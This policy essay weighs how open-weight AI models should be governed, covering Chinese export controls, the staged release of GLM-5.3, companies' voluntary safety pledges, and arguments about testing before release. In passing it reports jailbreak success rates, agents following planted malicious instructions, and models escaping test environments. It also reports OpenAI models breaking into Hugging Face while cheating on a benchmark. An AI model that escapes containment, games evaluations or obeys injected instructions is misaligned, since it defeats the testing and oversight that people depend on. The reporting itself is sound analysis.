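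Cheung and Wang judged in August that tiered governance was gaining support but was still only under discussion among scholars and in state media. They also quote a senior engineer at Z.AI who countered that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with them, and the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. This may be a fair assessment of the danger from other governments, but it is less reassuring about criminals, who can rent the hardware.

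### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry wanted partly to prevent misuse, for example through systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. The draft would prohibit exports of that technology and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws.

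It would also restrict the core technology of any large model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world (荣, 2026, *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*). The compute threshold closely matches California's. The ranking condition would catch efficient models that a compute threshold misses, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has only 1.6 trillion parameters. But a developer cannot be sure before training whether its model will make the top ten, and the model may drop out as others improve.

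Meeting a condition does not settle how the draft would treat a model, because that also depends on how the technology leaves China. The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the differences to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*:

| How restricted AI technology reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| It is already public through an open-source release or academic paper | Outside the controls |
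| The developer releases it as open source | Automatic licence or similar simplified procedure |
| The company installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Simplified procedure possible |
| The company deploys it locally abroad in other ways | Within the controls |
| Foreigners use it through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| The company supplies a lightweight version that runs on a user's device | Outside the controls |

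荣 concludes that the draft would not materially restrict the published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max or V4-Pro. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than two trillion parameters, but it is closed, so it cannot use the exemption for public technology.

The exemption doesn't cover a model's first release, because the model is not yet public. If the model meets one of the conditions, the developer would need the automatic licence, which the spokesperson said allows export almost as soon as the company applies. That leaves little time for a safety test, and none of the published explanations mentions one. However, the licensing step gives officials a formal point at which they could add requirements later.

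Under the draft, installing a model on one foreign customer's servers could require a full licence, while releasing it permanently to everyone in the world would need only a simple one. This is strange as safety policy, but it makes more sense if the main worry is that a foreign company will acquire Chinese technology for itself. 荣 traces the draft partly to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing blocked the deal.

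### Registration in the meantime

The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) requires exporters to register before they export any technology on the draft list. The requirement began on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It covers selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad and letting a foreign owner take control of the company that holds it. Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

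An open licence permits people abroad to use the model, so the wording appears to cover a new open release of listed technology. The form is poorly suited to such a release because it requires the recipient, destination country and expected export value, and a developer that posts its weights on Hugging Face doesn't know who the recipients will be.

DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered within a week. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI"出海"信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers the open release and overseas licensing of some recent models and some unreleased ones. This suggests that a company can clear several releases in advance.

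AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls the same event state approval. Both accounts rely on Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The ministry's announcement describes only a duty to submit information and no decision on whether the export may go ahead. The process may work as an approval in practice, but neither report mentions anyone testing the models.

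### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 was more cautious than these rules required. The company announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights. Z.AI said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more protection first, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that Z.AI gave trusted partners access and launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for weaknesses. Z.AI later widened hosted access, then published the weights on 28 August after what it called two extra weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation.

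The model card explains the caution. KIberblick reproduces Z.AI's own scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 130 |

GLM-5.3 did slightly better on CyberGym than the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It remained well behind them at turning a flaw into a working attack, although this skill had improved the most since GLM-5.2.

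Z.AI deserves credit for publishing scores that made its model look dangerous. But the company also decided who the trusted partners were, how long they had and what result would have justified withholding the weights. Two weeks is a short head start for defenders, who must find flaws, write patches and get people to install them. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview had given defenders several months.

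Anthropic's researchers tested the published model and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.AI and benefits when releasing open models looks reckless. Stronger refusals would not have stopped a skilled attacker, but the result means that even people who can't fine-tune a model could misuse this one, so whatever Z.AI did in those two weeks left the model's refusals weak.

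The licence also requires any organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a hosted service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This requirement exempts smaller hosts and covers a handful of very large companies, which are among the least likely to run a service for criminals.

### What other governments can do

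The European Commission can fine Moonshot or Z.AI under the AI Act, but it would have difficulty collecting the fine from a company with no staff or assets in Europe. It has more leverage over a developer that wants European customers for its hosted service.

American law gives the government less control over open-weight models than Chinese law does. Cheung and Wang write that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 export rule would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and the government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. By July 2026, officials and commentators in Washington were discussing bans on open models from particular countries, or labels showing where a model came from. A ban could stop American cloud companies from hosting Kimi K3 and American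 businesses from using it, but would do little about private copies.

Only the Chinese government can readily stop a Chinese developer before it publishes, and it has considered doing so. AsiaOne reports that officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft's easy route for open releases suggests that supporters of openness have prevailed for now.

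China has also made diplomatic promises that would be awkward to reconcile with a general retreat from open release. In July, 29 countries signed up as founding members of its World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to give developing countries better access to AI. The commerce ministry's spokesperson promised to further ease technology exports for cooperation among the organization's members.

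Talks between the US and Chinese governments have so far produced little that bears on open weights. In July, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) described the coming dialogue as more a sign of changing rivalry than of easing tensions, since both governments were tightening control over frontier AI. AsiaOne reports that the two countries have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In September they also set up a regular dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. None of these reported results requires developers to test models before releasing weights or limits what they may publish.

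The incident channel could still be useful. If American evaluators found that a newly published Chinese model could attack power grids, they could warn Beijing quickly, and China could do the same about an American model. Both governments could then alert grid operators, and Beijing could ask the Chinese developer to delay its next release.

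## Do developers keep safety promises that no law enforces?

Companies have kept some of their voluntary safety promises and neglected or withdrawn others. In mid-2026, four of the best-known open-weight developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.AI, still had not published a safety framework, though not all open-weight developers do worse than closed ones. Nearly all the evidence concerns large companies, because they signed the main pledges.

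### The 2023 White House commitments

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangers, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who found flaws and reporting publicly on what their models could do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept these promises. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

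The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A company failed an indicator if the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so some companies may have done more than they showed. But companies that made no image or audio models automatically got full marks for watermarking such content, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%. The study could not show whether companies acted because of their promises or would have done the same anyway.

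Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI, which all publish model weights. However, the paper's detailed table gives Palantir full marks in this area, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero.

This commitment fits open-weight developers badly. It covered "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and the indicators concerned secure storage, detection of insider threats and limits on staff access, which no longer matter once the weights are published. Security still matters before then, because a thief could leak a model that its developer had not finished testing or had decided to withhold. But a zero for Meta is less worrying than a zero for a company whose safeguards depend on keeping its weights secret. Wang and colleagues made a related criticism of the commitment,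 that some signatories barely develop models at all.

Leaving out the three security indicators gives a fairer comparison:

| Company | Main models | All 30 indicators | Without weight security | Testing by attack (red-teaming) | Rewards for reporting flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Closed | 83% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 80% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Google | Closed | 77% | 81% | 67% | 50% |
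| Amazon | Closed | 67% | 70% | 33% | 50% |
| Meta | Open | 67% | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| IBM | Open | 53% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Nvidia | Open | 50% | 56% | 67% | 0% |
| Stability AI | Open | 37% | 41% | 33% | 0% |

Excluding weight security, Meta scored slightly higher than Amazon. The other three open developers scored lower, but so did several companies that had little to do with open weights, such as Apple. Scores differed more clearly between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Its six members, including Meta, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

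The zero scores for rewarding outsiders who report flaws are harder to excuse than those for weight security, because an open-weight developer can pay for such reports as easily as a closed one can, and outsiders can examine its models more thoroughly. IBM and Nvidia described their models' abilities and limitations, but the researchers found no adequate report of safety evaluations from either.

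The pledges applied only to models more powerful than existing ones, which in the September 2023 version meant more powerful than the company's own best model. They therefore didn't cover most small open models, and the study can't show how carefully the makers of those models behave.

### Who has a safety framework now

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not release a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

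The latest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June:

| Company | Published framework | Grade for frameworks | Grade for risk assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | C− | D+ |
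| xAI | Yes | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | F |
| Z.AI | No | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

Mistral and Z.AI had signed the Seoul commitments, so they had broken a specific promise. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed. In November, Z.AI helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, but that framework is guidance for open-weight developers in general.

Openness may not explain the missing frameworks. All five companies that had one are American or American-owned, and the Future of Life Institute observed that they published or updated fuller versions as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Some of this voluntary progress may be preparation for binding law.

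The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its reviewers decided for themselves how to weight each indicator. One indicator asks whether a company prevents fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards, which no open-weight developer can do. That might lower some grades unfairly, but it doesn't explain a missing framework, because a developer can write down how it decides whether to release a model even if it can't control the copies afterward.

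Outsiders may not be able to tell from a framework alone whether a developer follows it. In 2025 Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own framework. Özcan and colleagues point out that the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. Meta therefore broke no promise by not publishing, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had done the assessment.

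By mid-2026 Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth in the institute's index. Reviewers credited it with a more detailed framework, more internal and outside testing, and rewards for finding flaws that could lead to catastrophe. But they also found that it handled chemical and biological risks inadequately, didn't disclose its thresholds and gave its board no power over releases. The grades cover the whole company, so they don't show how thoroughly Meta would assess an open release such as the one it planned for Muse Spark 1.2.

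### What developers publish with the weights

A developer without a framework could still report what it did to make a particular model safe. The ten technical reports in which Casper and colleagues found no tracing methods also described few other safeguards. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety. IBM devoted a section to this, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft about a paragraph each, and Alibaba and Google up to three sentences. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages, and only OpenAI reported testing hostile modifications.

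The documents for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these safeguards. That doesn't prove that the developers did nothing, and Casper and colleagues suggest that some safeguards may be missing because effective methods don't yet exist. Resistance to tampering is one example. But simple adversarial tests did exist, as OpenAI had shown.

### What government testers found

Outside tests can partly make up for what developers leave out. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Even DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get past refusals. The American models complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert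 them from a user's task.

CAISI tested how well the models resisted misuse as released. It ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains, so the results exclude any filters on DeepSeek's service. The figures are a good guide to what an unskilled person could get from a downloaded copy. They are a much weaker guide to what a skilled attacker could do, because such an attacker could fine-tune the refusals out of any open model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the four American models tested.

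CAISI also had a political role, since its parent department promotes American AI and the Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". This is a reason for other testers to repeat the evaluation, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

Its later reports are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building attacks but had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI again tested the model as released and called the results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. Z.ai had reported no results of its own on safeguards or hacking, though it published hacking scores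 with GLM-5.3 in August.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows the limits of relying on a developer's own tests. In an evaluation of capability and cost, CAISI (2026) found that the model performed like an American one released about eight months earlier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores, and the gap appeared mainly on tests DeepSeek had not reported. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, which made it harder to pick favourable ones.

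UK AISI and CAISI released their first findings on Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service and four days before it uploaded the weights. Moonshot kept to its schedule, and neither institute had the power to delay the upload.

### When companies do more than the law asks

Some developers have gone well beyond their legal duties. OpenAI adversarially tested gpt-oss, Thinking Machines delayed Inkling-Small, and Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3. Lawmakers can also copy voluntary practices. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly build reporting requirements around frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily.

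These cases show that careful open release is possible, at least for companies with money and staff. They don't show that competitors will follow.

Voluntary standards may also have some legal force already. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that American courts could use them to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. Courts often look at what an industry normally does, but common practice is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's lack of a working radio receiver counted as a breach of the duty of care. Tugs commonly went without one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it.

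By the same reasoning, a court might find a frontier developer careless for skipping a cheap hostile fine-tuning test, even if most of its competitors skipped it too. Makers of low-risk models would also have a defense for skipping expensive tests, since hiring biologists to test a small translation model would cost far more than any harm it was likely to prevent.

The tugboat comparison has limits, because an open-weight developer could argue that the criminal who altered and misused its model caused the harm. Kierans and colleagues respond that a nuclear plant operator can be liable for harm caused by outsiders if its security was inadequate. But unlike a nuclear operator, which can keep guarding its plant, an open-weight developer deliberately gives up control of its model. A court would have to decide whether publishing the weights was itself careless, and only after someone had been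 harmed.

Companies may also promise less if their promises can be used against them in court. Kierans and colleagues expect the opposite, because good records help a careful company defend itself. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that thorough documentation could reduce liability. That seems right for companies that already do the safety work, but a company that doesn't would have good reason to keep its commitments vague.

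### Vague promises, silence and unwillingness

Some promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. The White House commitments included "protecting children", and Meta got credit for working with child-protection groups even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The two people who scored companies on the commitments initially disagreed in about a quarter of the 480 cases, largely because the wording was ambiguous. Stelling and colleagues found the same problem when they assessed twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria.

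Better drafting can fix this without a law. A promise should state what the company will do and what evidence will show that it did so. An open-weight developer could promise to test a version of its model with the refusals removed and publish the scores before releasing the weights. The White House Accord of 2026 is an improvement in one respect, since it gives companies a deadline for hiring outside auditors.

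Precise wording doesn't help if a company keeps its work private. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. The remedy is a duty to report, with sensitive security details going only to a regulator. This would add little work for a careful developer, which has already done the safety work it would report. The V4-Pro case suggests that regulators would also need to run some tests of their own. Researchers need legal protection too, since Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers obstruct good-faith safety testing by legal or technical means.

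Neither remedy is enough when a company is unwilling to accept the disadvantages of keeping its promise. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement. Three of these four companies mainly sell access to closed models, so the problem is not limited to open-weight models.

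*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes the erosion to competition, because a company that spends money on safety can be undercut by one that doesn't. Companies can also rewrite their commitments on their own, without justifying the change to anyone. Clearer promises and fuller reports would make such a retreat easier to see but would not prevent it. Preventing it requires a duty that a regulator or court can enforce and that also binds the company's main competitors. If American law bound Meta but not Moonshot, Meta would still be under pressure to do less.

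## Should openness lighten a developer's duties?

Openness is a good reason to drop duties that a developer can't perform once its weights are public, but a poor reason to drop safety tests before release, when the developer still has full control of the model. Many arguments about "regulating open models" apply to only one of these two kinds of duty.

The dispute intensified in July 2026, when US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia, Meta and dozens of other companies also signed, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. Within days of the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wanted mandatory testing of all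 sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

### Should duties follow knowledge and control?

Slater argues that an actor's legal duties should reflect what it knows and controls, though he doesn't want to exempt open projects altogether. He objects to rules that assume one company makes a product, distributes it and governs how people use it, because the volunteers behind many Linux systems don't work that way. He points to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a product-security law that largely excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity. The Act also sets lighter rules for some organisations that look after open-source projects.

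MacCarthy regards publishing the weights as a separate business decision that should not change a company's duty to reduce its model's risks. This is a good argument against using Slater's principle to exempt frontier models. Unlike the Linux volunteers, who never had central control, a company that trains a frontier model has complete control of it until it chooses to give that up by publishing the weights.

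The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If duties depend on who controls the model, a developer should owe the most before release and much less afterwards. Later duties would fall on whoever gains control, such as a cloud company that hosts the model or a bank that builds a chatbot on it. The principle also supports a duty to publish documentation, since the developer knows best how it trained and tested the model.

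### Does safety depend on the model or on its use?

Slater also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety depends on deployment and the surrounding systems as well as the model. For example, a message that asks a customer to call about a suspicious payment is harmless when the bank sends it and fraudulent when criminals do. Testing the model could not distinguish the two, so banks and email providers are better placed than the developer to stop the fraud.

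The argument is weaker when the model supplies a rare skill, such as carrying out a long network attack by itself for an unskilled attacker. Developers can also build some safety into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, so everyone who downloaded the resulting models got them without that knowledge. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, adds that open release leaves safe deployment to users who often lack the expertise, resources or inclination for it.

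Testing a model before release makes the most sense for dangers that depend on scarce expertise, such as biological weapons. Rules for the people who deploy models and better defences for potential victims would probably do more to reduce fraud and spam.

### Do compliance costs fall hardest on open developers?

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that start-ups and open-source developers are least able to avoid the burden of state AI laws, because they can't easily keep a product out of one state or pass the cost on to customers. Both points apply especially to open-weight models, since a file on Hugging Face is available in every state and a free model has no price to raise.

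A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI considers similar complaints about California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. It concedes that the critics aren't exactly wrong but warns that their objections could apply to any law, since every law has some vague terms. This is a fair answer to complaints about vagueness but a less persuasive one about cost, because a law can burden small developers far more than large ones, and legislators can address that imbalance.

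Good measurements of the cost of compliance are scarce, partly because the laws are so new. The price of safety tests varies widely, but legal advice and paperwork cost roughly the same whatever the developer's size. If they came to $50,000, that would be 18% of the $280,000 in computing that a model needs to reach the EU's rough threshold for general-purpose models, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million.

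The comparison supports lighter duties for small developers, whether or not they publish their weights. A small company with a closed model would have the same paperwork as one with an open model, while large open-weight developers such as Alibaba and Meta can afford lawyers to handle it. Unpaid open developers have a further claim because they earn nothing from the release.

Current safety laws mostly provide this relief already through their compute and revenue thresholds. California's law on marking AI-generated content is an exception, because it may well cover a hobbyist who uploads an image model. The complaint about cost is therefore stronger against that law than against SB 53.

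### What would people lose without open models?

The industry letter's main claims are that open weights increase competition, give organisations control over their data, help defenders, and let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own. The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

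Open models help researchers repeat each other's work, because a downloaded model stays the same from one experiment to the next. Even Atkinson, a former lawyer at the open-model institute Ai2 who rejects most claims for open models, accepts this benefit. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

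Atkinson is much more sceptical that open models help competition and innovation. He argues that most major breakthroughs have come from closed developers and that companies have little reason to invest billions in a model that rivals can immediately copy. That reasoning has not held up well, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published models with more than a trillion parameters since mid-2025. They also compete on price, as the low cost of running V4-Pro in AISI's hacking tests showed. But he has a point about "democratisation", because few companies can afford to train such models even now, and most of those are large.

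The best evidence on defence comes from an attack in July 2026. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Hugging Face asked closed commercial models to analyse the attack logs, but they refused for security reasons, so it used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* points out that the stolen passwords and attack data never had to leave the company.

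Amodei agrees with the letter about access and customer control, and partly about competition. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. The Hugging Face case doesn't settle this, because GLM-5.2, which will work with attack code, could also help an attacker.

These benefits argue strongly against banning open models but only weakly against testing them. A test might have delayed GLM-5.2 by some weeks, and Hugging Face might then have had to use an older open model. That would have been a real drawback, but a much smaller one than having no open model at all.

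### Would restrictions push people to less accountable places?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may only move risky use out of sight, as people turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers and smuggled chips. Restrictions would also hit poorer countries hard. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. Organisations elsewhere can still download a small open model and run it on ordinary servers.

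The evidence for displacement is indirect. US prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The smuggling shows that people evade export controls, but not how many more chips would have reached the same buyers without the controls. The survey concerned company rules about public tools, and employers might solve that problem by running an approved open model themselves.

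Neither example involves a duty to test a model before release. If a developer has to delay publication by a few weeks, most users have little reason to go elsewhere. Gomes's argument is strongest against bans and against broad restrictions on small models, which are easy to copy and useful to people with little computing power. Gomes would keep weights open and build verification into AI chips instead, but acknowledges that chips already in use would have few or no such controls for years.

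### Are model weights protected speech?

A US law that stopped developers from publishing weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An article in the online legal publication Lawfare makes the ambitious argument that language models have a "clear claim" to treatment as "pure speech", though it admits that this is contestable. If courts accepted it, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

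The argument draws on disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required permission from the State Department, which refused. An appeals court ruled that his source code was protected speech because cryptographers use code to express ideas to one another. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, explains that the court explicitly declined to rule on object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before a new ruling. Other courts nevertheless adopted its reasoning about source code.

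Although Rozenshtein generally supports open-source models, he thinks weights are closer to object code, because even an expert can't read billions of numbers and people mostly use them to make a computer do something. He adds that protected code can still be regulated. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against distributing it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech objection to SB 1047 weak, though its authors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy.

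Rozenshtein's argument is less convincing about users. He accepts that limits on weights could violate the rights of people who want to use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate the rights of people who want to play it. But he argues that most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. Cloud access doesn't help a hospital that refuses to send patient records to an outside company.

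Whether the First Amendment protects a model's weights remains an open question. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect courts to let the government require approval before release even if the weights are protected. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the matter unclear and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

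The Supreme Court's 1965 decision on film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*, suggests what such protections might be. It required the censor to act within a short deadline and bear the burden of proof, and it required a court to rule promptly. Similar rules could work for open weights, because a developer can still release them after a brief delay but can't withhold them once they are published.

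Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test case. But that objection would help closed developers just as much as open ones. The First Amendment supports treating open models differently only when a rule delays or forbids publication, and it does not directly apply outside the United States.

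### Does the same capability pose the same danger?

MacCarthy argues that any good reason for the government to supervise the safety of closed models also applies to open ones. He acknowledges that agents using closed models caused some of the most disturbing recent incidents. But researchers reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. Nvidia, which campaigns for open models, made a similar point when it launched an alliance to promote them. According to Axios, it argued that the risks were not unique to open systems and "must be managed wherever advanced AI is deployed". That is a reasonable argument against exempting open models as well as against singling them out.

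Atkinson would also apply copyright, privacy and contract law equally to open and closed models. Training a model on pirated books doesn't become lawful just because the developer gives the model away. He thinks anyone who wants special treatment for open models should have to show that these models benefit society more than closed ones, and he finds little evidence that they do.

However, an open model is usually more dangerous than a closed one with the same abilities, as Atkinson himself points out, so "same capability, same danger" is too simple. Applied consistently, his point leads to stricter tests for open models, at least the most capable ones.

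In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that the conditions for release should become stricter as models become more capable, because developers currently decide by themselves whether to publish models they can't take back. They note that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with its refusals removed have appeared since OpenAI published it.

Defenders of open release can reply that society has time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, whose writer is neutral about open models, makes this point about AI takeover. If closed models were safe, they could use their lead of about six months to warn people about dangerous open models and help them prepare.

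Whether six months is enough depends on the danger. Software companies can repair many flaws in that time. Amodei worries more about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while building defenses would take years even in the best case. The permanence of a release is therefore a stronger reason for caution about biological abilities than about hacking.

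An exemption from safety review could also give a company a reason to publish the weights of a model that might do badly in one. Atkinson lists lighter treatment under the EU AI Act among the strategic reasons for embracing open source. The incentive is limited, since publishing the weights lets competitors sell the same model, and there is no clear case of a company publishing weights just to avoid a review. The EU's exemption creates less of this incentive than the US one because it excludes models with systemic risk.

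### Is testing pointless if anyone can remove the safeguards?

A common argument against testing open models is that the tested model won't be the one that criminals use. A developer might show that its model refuses dangerous requests, but someone could then remove the refusals in minutes. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, asked an open Chinese model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered.

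MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safety features from closed models, and that this doesn't justify leaving them out. Gomes cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. But the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI can monitor its fine-tuning service.

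It is better to test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the altered model can't do anything seriously dangerous, it matters little that people can remove its refusals. If the model is dangerous, the developer finds out while it can still withhold the weights. The ease of removing safeguards is therefore a sound argument against tests that only count refusals, but it makes testing the altered model's capabilities more important.

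If a model answers a question about poliovirus, such tests need to check whether the answer is correct and whether it is better than what a library could provide. Amodei accepts that test results could favour open models, and thinks testing should determine whether they pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce it.

### Are rules pointless if foreign models remain available?

The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop law-abiding companies and researchers while criminals abroad still downloaded the model. Amodei agrees that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

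MacCarthy compares this with the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Many governments have banned guns anyway and improved public safety. He also points out that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

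The comparison with guns is imperfect because somebody has to manufacture each gun, whereas copying a file costs almost nothing. Banning models from hosting sites and cloud services would probably be most effective against the largest ones, which need rented clusters of chips. It would do little to stop people from using an image generator that runs on a laptop.

Banning existing foreign models is a different policy from requiring developers to test new domestic ones. If an equally capable foreign model is already available, a domestic release may add little risk, and a good assessment will show this. If no foreign equivalent exists, a duty to test can keep a dangerous ability from becoming freely available. Open models trail the best closed ones by several months, so if an American company published the weights of its strongest model, people would get abilities that no foreign open model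 offered.

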